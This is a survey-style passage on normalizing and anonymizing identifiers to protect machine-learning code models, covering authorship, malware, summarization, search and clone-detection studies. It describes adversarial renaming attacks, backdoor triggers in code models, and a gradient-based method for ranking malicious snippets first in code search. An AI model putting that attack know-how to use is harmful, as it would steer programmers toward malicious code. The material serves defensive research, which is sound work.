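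No normalizer can give two programs the same text if and only if they behave the same way, because such a normalizer could be used to solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. Given any program p with a fixed input, one can write a program that runs p, discards its output and then prints 1, and another that only prints 1. The two behave the same way if and only if p stops, so comparing their normalized text would show whether p stops.

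Horlboge and colleagues reach the same limit while studying how to hide a programmer's identity. They ask whether a tool could rewrite code so that no method could tell which of several people had written it. If two people wrote programs with the same behaviour and the tool's outputs for them differed, someone could build a detector for that difference. The tool would therefore have to produce identical text for programs that behave alike, while programs that behave differently would still get different texts. Comparing its outputs would then decide whether any two programs behave alike, which is impossible.

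Four C functions that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers show how different equivalent code can look. One repeatedly takes remainders in a loop, another subtracts the smaller number from the larger, a third calls itself, and the last uses a floating-point library function. All four give the same answer for positive integers, but the subtracting version never stops if exactly one of the numbers is 0, so they are not equivalent for every input.

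A real normalizer must treat some equivalent programs as different or some different programs as the same. Its developer chooses which changes to standardise.

### Normalizing programs to identify their authors

In the authorship experiment described earlier, Wang and colleagues standardised 35 of the 42 changes available to the attacker. Their normalizer turns `for` loops into `while` loops, splits conditions joined by "and" or "or", and replaces C-style input and output commands with C++ ones. It also removes unused functions and global variables and converts all integer types to `long long`, the widest.

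The normalizer applies rules until none of them changes the program. A program's score is the sum of 16 counts, such as the number of `for` loops and the number of C-style commands. Each step lowers the score by at least 1, so a program with a score of s needs at most s steps.

Consider a loop that prints a list, followed by a Boolean variable:

```cpp
for (i = k; i > 0; i--)
    printf("%d", ans[i]);
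bool a = 0;
```

This has one `for` loop and one C-style output command, so its score is 2. An attacker rewrites it with a `while` loop, the C++ command `cout` and `false` instead of 0. The only remaining item that counts is the Boolean value `false`, so the score is 1. The normalizer needs two steps for the original and one for the attacker's version, and both end up as:

```cpp
i = k;
while (i > 0) {
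    cout << ans[i];
    i--;
}
bool a = 0;
```

Some of the normalization rules can change what a program does. For example, replacing `short` with `long long` may change the result of a program that overflowed a `short` variable, because the larger type can hold the number. This is acceptable here because the normalized program is only input to the model and never runs.

The normalizer leaves names unchanged and does not reverse function in-lining, in which an attacker replaces a call with the body of the called function. Wang and colleagues considered in-lining hard to do safely because code in other files may need the original function.

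The training and test code were both normalized. The data came from a programming competition and contained 1,632 files by 204 authors, all of whom had solved the same eight problems. Each model was trained on seven problems and tested on the eighth.

*Robust Learning against Relational Adversaries* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the study, compares three attackers. All three search through sequences of changes, concentrating on those that look most promising. The table shows accuracy for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and for an LSTM, a neural network that reads its input as a sequence.

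| Attack | Random forest, no defence | Random forest, normalized | LSTM, no defence | LSTM, adversarial training | LSTM, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 76.1% | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| 35 changes, attacker ignores the normalizer | 13.2% | 72.3% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 73.7% |
| 35 changes, attacker takes the normalizer into account | 13.2% | 70.5% | 21.1% | 30.8% | 71.2% |
| All 42 changes, attacker takes the normalizer into account | 1.0% | 37.3% | 0.9% | 25.2% | 49.9% |

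With a perfect normalizer, the 35 changes would have no effect, and the normalized models would score the same in the first three rows. The LSTM instead lost 7.5 points against the attacker who accounted for the normalizer. The normalizer always terminates, but it may turn two equivalent programs into different texts.

The last row shows a much larger gap. When the attacker could use all 42 changes, the search mostly chose the seven that the normalizer did not cover. Normalization still helped a great deal, but against this attacker the LSTM's break-even share of attacked inputs rises from the 12% calculated earlier to about 17%.

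### Changes that work in only one direction

Malware authors can add library calls that do nothing useful, but they can't remove the calls their program needs. If a normalizer gave two programs the same form whenever adding calls could turn one into the other, it would give every program the same form, because any list of calls can be built by adding to an empty one.

Wang and colleagues combined two defences in a malware detector that checks which of 22,761 library calls a Windows program uses. They sorted interchangeable calls into nearly 2,000 groups and recorded only whether a program used any call from each group, so an attacker gained nothing by swapping one call for another in the same group. They used adversarial training to defend against attacks that add calls.

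The detector with the combined defence missed 5.0% of malware without an attack and 5.5% under attack. With adversarial training alone, the detector missed 5.8% without an attack and 27.9% under attack. The undefended detector missed all the attacked malware. The combined defence raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 10.0% to 11.9%. A tool can't freely replace the names of library calls because they are defined outside the program, but it can still hide differences between calls that do the same job.

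### Broader normalization for pre-trained models

CoDefense, by Tian and colleagues, normalizes code at several levels to protect pre-trained code models against renaming, dead code and changes of structure. It normalizes both the training data and the code that the model later receives.

*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) reports that models trained on code that followed one rule for spaces and line breaks became significantly worse at finding vulnerabilities when the test code followed another.

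Tian and colleagues tested three models, CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, on clone detection, vulnerability detection and code summarization. Two of their three attacks, WIR-Random and ALERT, rename variables. The third, StyleTransfer, inserts dead code and changes the program's structure. The defense, CoDefense, stopped 95.33% of the attacks on average and took 85.86% less time than adversarial training.

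Two of the three attacks only rename variables, so the average reflects renaming more than the other changes. If the average weights the three attacks equally, CoDefense stopped at least 86% of the StyleTransfer attacks, because it can't have stopped more than 100% of the other two. These figures don't measure how much accuracy the models lost on ordinary code.

Tian and colleagues left out attacks that insert calls to malicious or non-existent libraries. These calls can change what the program does, and the researchers assume that other checks, such as tests or vulnerability scanners, will catch such changes.

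### New names from a language model

UniCode, described in *UNICODE* (2025), handles only renaming but adds a second step to placeholder substitution. It first replaces all identifiers with placeholders. A large language model then replaces the placeholders with new, meaningful names. The developer fine-tunes the final model on the renamed code, and later inputs go through the same two steps.

For the function that averages prices, the language model might replace `var1` with `items` and `var2` with `multiplier`. These names can't restore information that was only in the original names, because the language model never receives those. But they make the code look more like the code the final model was pre-trained on, and they can express in words what the structure already implies.

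The guarantee against renaming holds if the first step is a true canonicalizer and the language model doesn't sample its answers at random. A misleading string or library call could lead the language model to choose misleading names.

UniCode was the best defence in 82.22% of the combinations tested, and its average improvement over the other methods ranged from 9.86% to 46.1%. The project's data record lists accuracies of 96.40% to 97.47% for clone detection, 58.13% to 64.13% for vulnerability prediction and 84.37% to 88.99% for defect prediction. It gives only one figure for each model and task, so these numbers don't show how much normalization reduces accuracy.

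Language models can also rewrite code into a standard style, but this works less well on structural changes. *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models* (2025) tested ten language models on code with hidden triggers, patterns that make a compromised model output the attacker's answer. The language models removed almost all triggers made by inserting code, but even the best removed only 48.17% of those made by rewriting code in an equivalent form.

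## Code summarization and function naming without names

A summary should tell the reader what a piece of code is for, and programmers put much of that information into names. The operations alone are often not enough to determine the purpose. A function that returns `var1 * var2` may compute the area of a rectangle, the price of an order or the distance a car has travelled. Removing names does less harm to performance on tasks that depend only on behaviour. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* (Wen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1's Pass@1 for translating programs into Python fell only from 92.9% to 90.0% after obfuscation that included renaming.

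### Where the words of a summary come from

LeClair, Jiang and McMillan (2019), in *A Neural Model for Generating Natural Language Summaries of Program Subroutines*, give this Java method as an example:

```java
public Config tokenUrl(String tokenUrl) {
    this.tokenUrl = tokenUrl;
    return this;
}
```

For a method that the programmer had commented "sets the token url", the model generated exactly that comment when it had access to the names. With only the syntax tree, it generated "sets the value of the UNK property". This output captures that the method stores a value, but the structure doesn't show what the value is.

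This overlap between names and comments is common. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2024), in *Analyzing the Performance of Large Language Models on Code Summarization*, studied the Python functions in CodeXGLUE, whose reference summaries come from the programmers' documentation. They scored summaries with BLEU, which counts how many of the one- to four-word sequences in a summary also occur in the reference. Models tended to score higher when more of the reference's words appeared in the code, and half of the summaries scored zero when none did.

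A function-naming model has to predict words the programmer chose, and the function's body often doesn't contain them. *An empirical study on Java method name suggestion* (2022) found that 43% of the words in method names were missing from the method bodies. The F1 score of code2seq was 29% lower on methods whose bodies lacked the words in their names. The model could still name some of these methods correctly because it had seen methods with similar syntax trees in training.

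### Early tests on code without words

LeClair and colleagues trained their model on about two million Java methods and tested it on methods from other projects. With the words in the code intact, it reached a BLEU score of 19.6. When they replaced every word except the names of official Java library classes with one shared token and retrained the model, the score fell to 9.5. A shared token also hides which uses belong to the same variable, but that may not matter much here, since Chirkova and Troshin's function-naming models did not use that information.

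*code2seq* (2018) includes a similar test for function naming. The full model had an F1 score of 53.23. It scored 26.07 without identifiers, types, library calls and constants, and 48.53 with those words but without the inner nodes of the syntax tree. The model therefore did much better with the words alone than with the structure alone.

Placeholders remove less than these tests did, because they leave library calls and constants in place. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2022) reports that placeholders lowered the F1 score for function naming by 13.26% in Java and 30.18% in Python. The drop may be smaller in Java partly because its type declarations still give clues about what each variable holds.

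Wrong names did more damage. Gao and colleagues replaced the identifiers in the test code with random ones from elsewhere in the dataset. The score of CodeBERT, a pre-trained model of code, fell from 46.38 to 25.90 in Java and from 37.64 to 5.05 in Python. With another model, renaming one variable from `arr` to `f` changed the predicted function name from "sort" to "open". They suspect that the model had learned to associate `f` with files, because Java functions called "open" often use `f` as the name of a file variable.

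Sontakke and colleagues (2022), in *Code Summarization*, found that masking names and comments made summaries worse. Small edits that drastically changed the program's logic, which a good summarizer should reflect, had no corresponding effect. Yan and Li had warned in 2021, in *Towards Generating Summaries for Lexically Confusing Code through Code Erosion*, that summarizers were likely to fail on code whose names don't match its function.

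By contrast, *Understanding Code Semantics* (2023) reports that renaming had little impact on the summaries of CodeT5, another pre-trained model, in Java, Python and JavaScript if the model had been trained properly. In later results for the same model, training reduced the loss from renaming but did not remove it.

### Changing only the function's name

Haldar and Hockenmaier changed only the function's name. In one version, they replaced each letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that `get_vid_from_url` became `hfu_wje_gspn_vsm`. In another, they replaced it with the name of a different function. They also tested the models on the first line of each function, without its body. The table shows BLEU scores.

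| Model | Original name | Shifted letters | Another function's name | First line only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, trained on original code | 17.66 | 11.59 | 11.34 | 13.94 |
| CodeT5, trained on changed code | 17.66 | 14.80 | 13.12 | 15.27 |
| PaLM 2 | 19.23 | 18.72 | 15.69 | 11.90 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 22.41 | 21.25 | 21.23 | 18.16 |

CodeT5 did better with the first line alone than with a complete function whose name had changed. The two larger models, both from 2023, depended less on the function's name, presumably because they made better use of the other names in the code. But Llama 2 kept 81% of its score without the function's body. Either the first line usually reveals what a function does, or a summary can score well on BLEU without describing it correctly.

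### Classes and competition programs

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, scored summaries with a language model instead of by word overlap. They compared ClassEval, which contains whole Python classes with descriptive names such as `MinesweeperGame` and `check_won`, with LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to competitive-programming problems with mostly very short names. The median variable name has about eight characters in ClassEval and about two in LiveCodeBench.

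Four models summarised the code before and after renaming. The new names included numbered placeholders, strings of similar-looking characters, terms from unrelated fields such as medicine, and misleading names. GPT-4o compared each summary with a reference and rated it from 1 to 5. Le and colleagues converted these ratings to a scale up to 100 and combined the results for the different kinds of new names.

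| Code | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClassEval, classes | 87.3 → 58.7 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 |
| ClassEval, methods | 65.9 → 44.6 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 | 56.0 → 48.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 73.4 → 70.1 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 77.5 → 78.2 |

GPT-4o recognised the game in the Minesweeper class and described how a player wins. After the identifiers were renamed, it gave a line-by-line description of updates to a grid and never mentioned a game. Such a description can be accurate and still get a low rating because it misses the purpose stated in the reference.

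The competition programs lost much less. One of them takes each pair of characters at equal distances from the two ends of a string and sets both to whichever comes first in the alphabet. The result is always a palindrome, which a model can infer from the operations. GPT-4o's summary included this with either set of variable names. Replacing short names also removes less information, though the two benchmarks differ in other ways, such as program size.

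GPT-4o was both one of the models tested and the judge, and may have scored its own wording higher. This can't explain the whole pattern, since the other three models also lost between 11 and 20 points on classes. A more serious limitation is that the combined scores don't separate the effect of missing names from that of misleading ones.

### Four ways to name the same code

Shen and colleagues do separate them, in an evaluation framework called Face/Off. They took 600 functions from CodeSearchNet, a collection of open-source code with descriptions, and tested each under four naming conditions. Applied to the function that averages prices, the conditions might look like this:

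| Condition | Possible first line | Source of the names |
|---|---|---|
| Original | `def mean_price(items, rate):` | The programmer |
| Similar | `def average_cost(products, factor):` | Names that CodeBERT represents by similar vectors |
| Placeholders | `def func0(var0, var1):` | A fixed numbering |
| Misleading | `def find_user(accounts, email):` | Another function, chosen at random |

For the last condition, they matched the names of the two functions by type and order of appearance. They didn't search for names that would fool a particular model, so a renaming attack could do more harm. They also didn't check that the two functions were unrelated, so some of the "misleading" names may fit by chance.

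The next table gives ROUGE-L scores for the summaries. The first three models received two worked examples in the prompt, and Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the other two on ordinary code. The study appeared in September 2026, but all five models date from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 18.75 | 14.08 | 14.97 | 12.76 |
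| GPT-4o-mini | 17.81 | 15.33 | 14.44 | 13.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 19.92 | 17.34 | 15.94 | 14.55 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 20.06 | 15.87 | 12.98 | 9.66 |
| CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.98 | 16.75 | 11.69 |

Placeholders lowered the scores of the three prompted models by about a fifth. Misleading names lowered them further, and hurt the fine-tuned models most.

Replacing identifiers with similar names should preserve most of the meaning, yet for GPT-4o-mini it caused almost three quarters as much loss as placeholders, and for GPT-3.5-turbo it was worse than placeholders. Some of the replacements were probably poor, since names with similar vectors need not mean the same thing. A model also loses credit if it writes "cost" because the code now uses `cost`, but the reference uses "price".

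### Missing names and misleading names

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell if a description matched a piece of code. The model answered yes or no, so the wording of a summary could not affect its score. Half of the descriptions were correct and the rest belonged to other functions. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 88.26% with the original names, 84.65% with similar names, 79.73% with placeholders and 67.89% with misleading names.

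With placeholders, the model still rejected every wrong description, but the share of correct descriptions it accepted fell from 76.51% to 59.45%. This could mean that it no longer understood the code, or only that it had become more likely to reject any description. With misleading names, it accepted 39.18% of the correct descriptions.

A third test helps distinguish these explanations. The model was given a description of the code and a description of the function that had supplied the misleading names, and had to choose the one that matched the code. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

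| Model | Original | Placeholders | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

Removing the names barely lowered the scores of three of the models. They could still tell which description fitted, so much of their loss in the yes-or-no test must have come from a tendency to answer no. Misleading names lowered the same models' scores by at least 20 points, because the names pointed to the wrong description. The choice is easy, however, because the two descriptions usually concern unrelated topics, and a library call or a string may be enough to decide between them. A score of 98.98% therefore doesn't show that the model could have written a good summary.

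Misleading names also shifted the summaries toward the function the names came from. These summaries resembled that function's description more than a random one, but they resembled the correct description most, so the models were using both the names and the code.

As a defence, anonymization would raise GPT-4o-mini's score in the two-description test from 76.11% to 98.98% on attacked code without lowering it on ordinary code. The break-even share of attacked inputs, calculated as before, is therefore zero for GPT-4o-mini, and it is 28% for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-4o-mini's summaries, the ROUGE-L scores give a break-even share of about 83%, because placeholders score only slightly better than misleading names.

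### Which names matter most

To compare kinds of identifiers, Shen and colleagues replaced one randomly chosen name in each function. The average ROUGE-L score was 16.78 when they replaced the function's name, 18.49 for a parameter and 19.03 for a local variable. The function's name had the largest effect even though it appeared only 1.1 times on average, compared with 3.3 times for a parameter. A tool that keeps top-level function names, as Barkhordar and Thapa's normalizer does, would therefore leave an attacker the most useful name to replace.

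External names matter too. Shen and colleagues hid these names wherever the code used them by adding the lines described earlier, such as `var5 = sum`. To control for the extra lines, they compared the results with those for code that had placeholders and a similar block of unused code.

| Model | Matching, external names visible | Matching, external names hidden | ROUGE-L, visible | ROUGE-L, hidden |
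|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.15% | 53.70% | 13.29 | 12.73 |
| LLaMA3 70B | 88.11% | 85.86% | 14.47 | 13.73 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.60% | 83.67% | 14.16 | 13.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.34% | 75.51% | 13.68 | 13.47 |

Every score fell, though not by much, perhaps because the models could still read the original names in the added lines.

### Training on placeholders

Fine-tuning on anonymized code recovered part of the loss. Shen and colleagues trained CodeT5 on three versions of the same data and measured ROUGE-L:

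| Training data | Original names | Placeholders | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.64 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Anonymized | 20.85 | 19.24 | 14.95 |
| Half of each | 22.68 | 19.28 | 12.34 |

When placeholders replace the names in both training and use, the model scores 19.24, 15% below the ordinary model on ordinary code. Without retraining, the score is 26% lower. Placeholders give a higher average score once the share of code with these misleading names passes a break-even point, which retraining lowers from 54% to 31%. For the two other models that Shen and colleagues retrained, the break-even points are 38% and 44%.

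The model trained on both kinds of code matched the ordinary model on code with original names and the anonymized model on code with placeholders. A developer could therefore use one model for both and anonymize only code from untrusted sources. Mixed training gave little protection when the code was not anonymized, as the last column shows.

Shen and colleagues also prompted the larger models with a warning that names might be unreliable and an instruction to replace them with placeholders before answering. This improved several of the scores under misleading names, but the scores always stayed below those with the original names. Using a program to replace the names before the code reaches the model doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

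### Do word-overlap scores exaggerate the loss?

Suppose the reference summary for the price function is "return the mean price of the items", and compare two candidates:

- "compute the average cost across a list"
- "return the maximum price of the items"

The first summary is reasonably accurate but shares only the word "the" with the reference. Each text has seven words, so precision, recall and ROUGE-L are all 1/7, or 0.14. The second summary is wrong, but it shares six words with the reference in the same order and scores 6/7, or 0.86. A model without access to the programmer's words is more likely to produce something like the first summary, so its score will fall even if its summaries are just as accurate.

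When Shen and colleagues put all the tokens of each function in random order, GPT-3.5-turbo's ROUGE-L score fell from 18.75 to 15.04. The model scored about the same, 14.97, on intact programs with placeholder names. For this score, informative words in random order were as useful as a working program without them. This may be because a one-sentence summary can often score adequately by naming the right topic.

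Copying the function's full name explains little of this, because only 2 of the 600 reference descriptions contained the exact name. Individual words from the names can appear in the others.

Word-overlap scores can also make the loss look smaller than it is, because even a useless summary gets some credit for words like "the" and "returns". If an unrelated summary scored 8, for instance, a fall from 18 to 15 would be a 17% drop in the full score but a 30% drop in the 10 points above that baseline.

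This problem is worse with BERTScore, which compares words by their vectors and so counts synonyms as similar. Haldar and Hockenmaier found a median score of 84.33 for summaries and their references, and 75.03 for unrelated pairs. Average BERTScore also had a correlation of 0.87 with average BLEU across models and versions of the code, so switching to it would not have changed their conclusions.

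The loss is unlikely to be mainly an artefact of measuring word overlap. Le and colleagues used a judge that was supposed to rate meaning, and the scores for classes still fell by 13% to 33%. The ROUGE-L scores of Shen and colleagues' prompted models fell by 14% to 20% when placeholders replaced the names. The two studies used different code and renamings, so these ranges can't show which measure is more accurate.

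Both methods compare the summary with a reference that reflects the original names. *Agent4cs* (Tang, Sarikayak and colleagues, 2026) evaluates summaries of ordinary and renamed code from six repositories with a wider set of measures. These are word overlap and vector similarity to a reference, a measure that compares the summary directly with the code, a language-model judge, and ratings by three software developers. The direct comparison does not depend on the reference's wording, but it uses a model that takes the code as input and may itself rely on names.

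Their seven models include GPT-5, from 2025, the newest in any of these summarization studies. Later models may infer more from structure, such as recognising Minesweeper from its rules. But once `tokenUrl` is renamed, they still couldn't tell that it holds a token's URL unless something else in the code showed it.

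## Code search and clone detection without names

Code search matches a query in ordinary language to code, while clone detection compares pieces of code with each other. A search model turns the query and every snippet into vectors, then ranks the snippets by how close their vectors are to the query's. Most of the ordinary language in a program is in its names, so without them the model has to infer from the operations what a person would call the result. A clone detector doesn't need to make that inference, because it can still compare loops, conditions and library calls when both snippets contain placeholders.

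### Removing one kind of name at a time

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* They used GraphCodeBERT, a version of CodeBERT that also learns from where each variable gets its value (data flow). They replaced the names of variables, function definitions and function calls with random strings, first separately and then together. In another test, they shuffled real names instead, so a sorting function might get the name of an encryption function. The search model had to find the right snippet among 1,000 candidates.

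The table gives MRR (multiplied by 100) for code search and F1 for clone detection. The same figures appear in an earlier version of the study, *Which Features are Learned by CodeBERT* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2023).

| Names replaced | Search, Java | Search, Python | Clone detection, Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.36 | 68.17 | 94.87 |
| Variables | 67.73 | 59.80 | 92.64 |
| Function definitions | 60.89 | 55.43 | 93.97 |
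| Function calls | 69.84 | 65.61 | 94.72 |
| All three | 17.42 | 24.09 | 86.77 |
| All three, with shuffled real names | 17.03 | 23.73 | 84.76 |

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of GraphCodeBERT on each renamed dataset, training on 80% of the examples and testing on the rest, so a mismatch between training and test code can't explain the losses. The scores with original names come from the GraphCodeBERT paper, so differences of a point or two may only reflect different test data.

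In Java search, the separate losses are 2.63, 9.47 and 0.52 points, which add up to 12.62. Replacing all three kinds of name together cost 52.94 points, more than four times as much. The likely reason is that the different kinds of name repeat the same words and can stand in for one another. Consider a function that matches the query "load the configuration":

```python
def load_config(config_path):
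    return read_config(config_path)
```

If a function's name, its parameter and the name of the function it calls all contain the word "config", removing any one of these kinds of name still leaves the word in the code at least twice. Replacing all three leaves `def func1(var1): return func2(var1)`, which could do almost anything. An experiment that removes only one kind of name can therefore make a model look much less dependent on names than it is.

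Random strings are also long and take up space in the model's limited input, but this can't be the main cause of the collapse, because shuffled real names lowered performance just as much. The score of 17.42 is still far above the roughly 0.7 that ranking 1,000 candidates at random would give.

Canonicalization would probably hurt performance less than the "all three" row suggests. Most call names in these isolated functions are external names, which a canonicalizer keeps. In the example, `read_config` would stay and still match the query. Wang and colleagues didn't test the closest equivalent to canonicalization, replacing variable and definition names but keeping call names.

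### Why clone detectors lose less

Changing all the names lowered the model's F1 score for clone detection by only 8.10 points. The loss is not negligible, though, because the gap between the score and a perfect 100 grew from 5.13 to 13.23, more than two and a half times its original size. Wang and colleagues point out that people who copy code often change its names to hide the copying, so a detector has to recognize copied code without relying on names.

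The test set may also make the task look easier than it is, because it comes from BigCloneBench, whose Java clones cover only ten common functionalities. A model can learn which library calls and code patterns go with each functionality, and may need names more for one it has never seen.

Removing names makes one class of clones easier to detect. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual classification. Type-1 clones differ only in comments and layout. Type-2 clones may also differ in identifiers, types and literal values, and Type-3 clones may also differ in some statements. Type-4 clones do the same job with different syntax. Canonicalization turns Type-2 clones that differ only in identifiers into identical text, so a simple string comparison finds them without machine learning.

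Canonicalizing names does much less for the other types of clone. Xu and colleagues tested detectors trained on unchanged code by rewriting one snippet in each pair with 51 kinds of change that preserve behaviour, all applied together. Only one of the 51 is renaming. Of 25 combinations of detector and dataset that started above 90% F1, 21 lost at least 10 points. CodeBERT fell from 94.06% to 19.89% on solutions from the programming contest Google Code Jam. The test doesn't show how much of the loss came from renaming, but canonicalizing names would leave the other 50 kinds of change in place.

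### Placeholders and misleading names in search

The Face/Off study, which compared four ways of naming identifiers in the same code, also covers search. Shen and colleagues tested CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, both fine-tuned for search, and OpenAI's commercial embedding model Text-embedding-3, which produces vectors for comparison. The scores are again MRR times 100.

| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholders | Misleading |
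|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 93.98 | 86.78 | 79.81 | 45.82 |
| Text-embedding-3 | 91.48 | 78.13 | 72.15 | 47.21 |

GraphCodeBERT lost 14 points with placeholders, compared with 53 in the "all three" test on Java. The two studies used different data. Shen and colleagues also left external names in place, so much of the vocabulary that could match a query remained. CodeBERT, which has the same architecture but doesn't use data flow, lost 20 points. Data flow doesn't depend on names, so it may have helped GraphCodeBERT compensate for the missing ones.

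Misleading names hurt performance far more than placeholders here, whereas in the earlier experiment shuffled names were hardly worse than random strings. Training probably explains the difference. Fine-tuning on shuffled names teaches a model not to rely on them, whereas a model fine-tuned on ordinary code still relies on names when they are misleading.

The break-even formula shows when placeholders would improve the average search score. For CodeBERT, the share of attacked inputs would have to exceed

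p* = (93.05 − 72.77) / (93.05 − 37.06) = 20.28 / 55.99 ≈ 36%

For GraphCodeBERT the share is about 29%, and for Text-embedding-3 about 44%. These figures rest on three assumptions, and all of them are doubtful:

- The models can't do better on placeholders. In fact, fine-tuning on anonymized code might raise their scores, as it did for summarization.
- The attacker picks names at random. A search for harmful names could lower CodeBERT's share, though not below its relative loss on clean code, 22%.
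- Attacked and clean inputs don't affect each other. This is wrong for search, because every snippet competes with all the others for a place in the ranking.

### Pushing the wrong snippet to the top

An attacker can make a wrong answer look better without disguising the right one, for example to get programmers to copy malicious code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, rename identifiers in irrelevant snippets to bring them closer to a chosen query. For the query "fastest way to load data", their attack renamed a function from `write_fits` to `load_fast` and its parameter `self` to `data`, among other changes. On CodeT5+, a small open model from 2023, the changes raised the similarity between query and code from 0.26 to 0.68.

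The attack works on tokens, the pieces into which a model splits names. To replace a token t, it looks for the token t′ with the highest value of

(e(t′) − e(t)) · G + 0.1 × max over q of e(q) · e(t′)

where e is a token's embedding, G is the gradient of the similarity, summed over all the places where t occurs in that identifier, and q runs over the tokens of the query. The part with G estimates how much the replacement would raise the similarity, much as DAMP estimates a change in the loss. The other part favours tokens that resemble words in the query. The attacker needs the gradients of only one model, because the new names also work on others. The same renamed function went from 0.02 to 0.47 on Nomic-embed-code, a model about 60 times larger.

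When Wang and colleagues attacked a tenth of the irrelevant snippets for each query, using CodeT5+ to choose the names, MRR fell from 83.03 to 5.95 for Nomic-embed-code and from 87.06 to 9.52 for Voyage-code-3, a commercial model. MRR can fall this far because each query's score is the reciprocal of the correct snippet's rank, so a query scores 1/51 if 50 attacked snippets rank above the correct one.

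A more realistic test had 20 queries share one collection of 500 snippets, with one planted snippet per query. MRR fell from 79.0 to 40.8 for CodeT5+ but only from 81.2 to 66.8 for Nomic-embed-code. The right answer nearly always stayed in the top five. Against an attack this limited, using placeholders could lose more MRR than it recovers. But MRR doesn't measure the main danger, because it penalizes a malicious snippet in first place no more than a harmless one.

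In both tests, the break-even formula uses the share of queries that an attacker targets, not the share of snippets the attacker has changed.

Large language models that read the candidate functions directly were also vulnerable to renaming. Wang and colleagues gave each model a description and a set of functions, two of which they had renamed. In C++, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy at choosing the right function fell from 92% to 70%, and Gemini-3.1-Pro's fell from 92% to 72%. The effect depended on natural-looking names. When the attack ignored naming conventions such as underscores and capital letters, accuracy recovered to 87% and 90%.

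Fine-tuning was a poor defence. Training CodeT5+ only to resist the attack cut the share of queries with the right answer in the top five from 88.0% to 42.6%. Training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked examples preserved search quality and stopped attacks prepared in advance. But attacks that used the fine-tuned model's gradients still raised similarity by 0.35 on average, nearly as much as the 0.40 before the defence.

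Canonicalizing every snippet before computing its vector would stop this attack, though Wang and colleagues did not test that defense. The attacker could still plant words from the query in strings or other text that the canonicalizer keeps.

### Benchmarks that hide names on purpose

Some researchers remove names from test code to find out whether search models understand programs or only match words. The best-known example is AdvTest, a Python test set in CodeXGLUE, in which Lu and colleagues renamed every function `func` and its variables `arg0`, `arg1` and so on. They made the set after finding that normalizing names lowered CodeBERT's mean reciprocal rank (MRR) on Python from 86.9 to 50.7. AdvTest is harder still because each query searches all 19,210 test functions instead of 1,000, and CodeBERT scored 27.19 on it.

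AdvTest measures the effect of a mismatch between training and test data as well as the loss of information, because its training code keeps the original names and only its development and test code uses placeholders. *GenCodeSearchNet* (2023) uses AdvTest because of this mismatch, to test how well models perform on code that differs from their training code. Some informative names remain after normalization, so *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), which still uses AdvTest, is only partly right to describe it as forcing models to rely on semantics instead of shared words. In Lu and colleagues' own example, the query is for code that scans a string for substrings matching some patterns, and the normalized function still calls `re.findall`, Python's function for doing this.

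Newer embedding models do much better on AdvTest without any training on its data. *OASIS* (2025) reports that OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large has an MRR of 46.84 on AdvTest and 70.84 on ordinary Python functions. The paper's own OASIS model scored 57.27 and 73.69, respectively. Its training included many wrong answers from the same project as the right one. These often share the right answer's vocabulary, so the model had to learn finer distinctions. The two test sets have different candidates, so the gaps between their scores are not due to names alone.

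*Deep Code Search with Naming-Agnostic Contrastive Multi-View Learning* (2024) introduces CoSQA-Var, a benchmark that replaces each variable name with one from elsewhere in the dataset, so it tests misleading names as well as missing ones. *Scientific Code Search at Scale* (2026) masks identifiers in its benchmark, partly because programmers often search without knowing the names used in the code. But masking also removes related names that could help a programmer who doesn't know the exact one.

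*CLARC* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison, using a C and C++ benchmark with 1,245 test pairs of queries and compilable functions. Language models wrote the queries and were told not to use identifier names, so BM25, a standard word-matching method, scored below 16 even on the original code. The embedding models scored much higher, but most scored far lower when placeholders such as `func_a` and `var_b` replaced the names. They must have been using the meanings of the names, not just matching words in the query.

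The table shows MRR before and after this replacement for three groups of functions. The last group includes the code of the helper functions that each function calls.

| Model | Standard library only | Custom types | Helper functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ | 58.84 → 40.18 | 46.67 → 15.67 | 17.78 → 5.21 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-large | 80.16 → 70.13 | 81.66 → 37.14 | 78.76 → 29.44 |
| Voyage-code-3 | 86.93 → 84.22 | 92.10 → 77.18 | 85.43 → 58.58 |
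| Nomic-embed-code | 86.23 → 84.03 | 91.61 → 67.65 | 64.93 → 34.22 |
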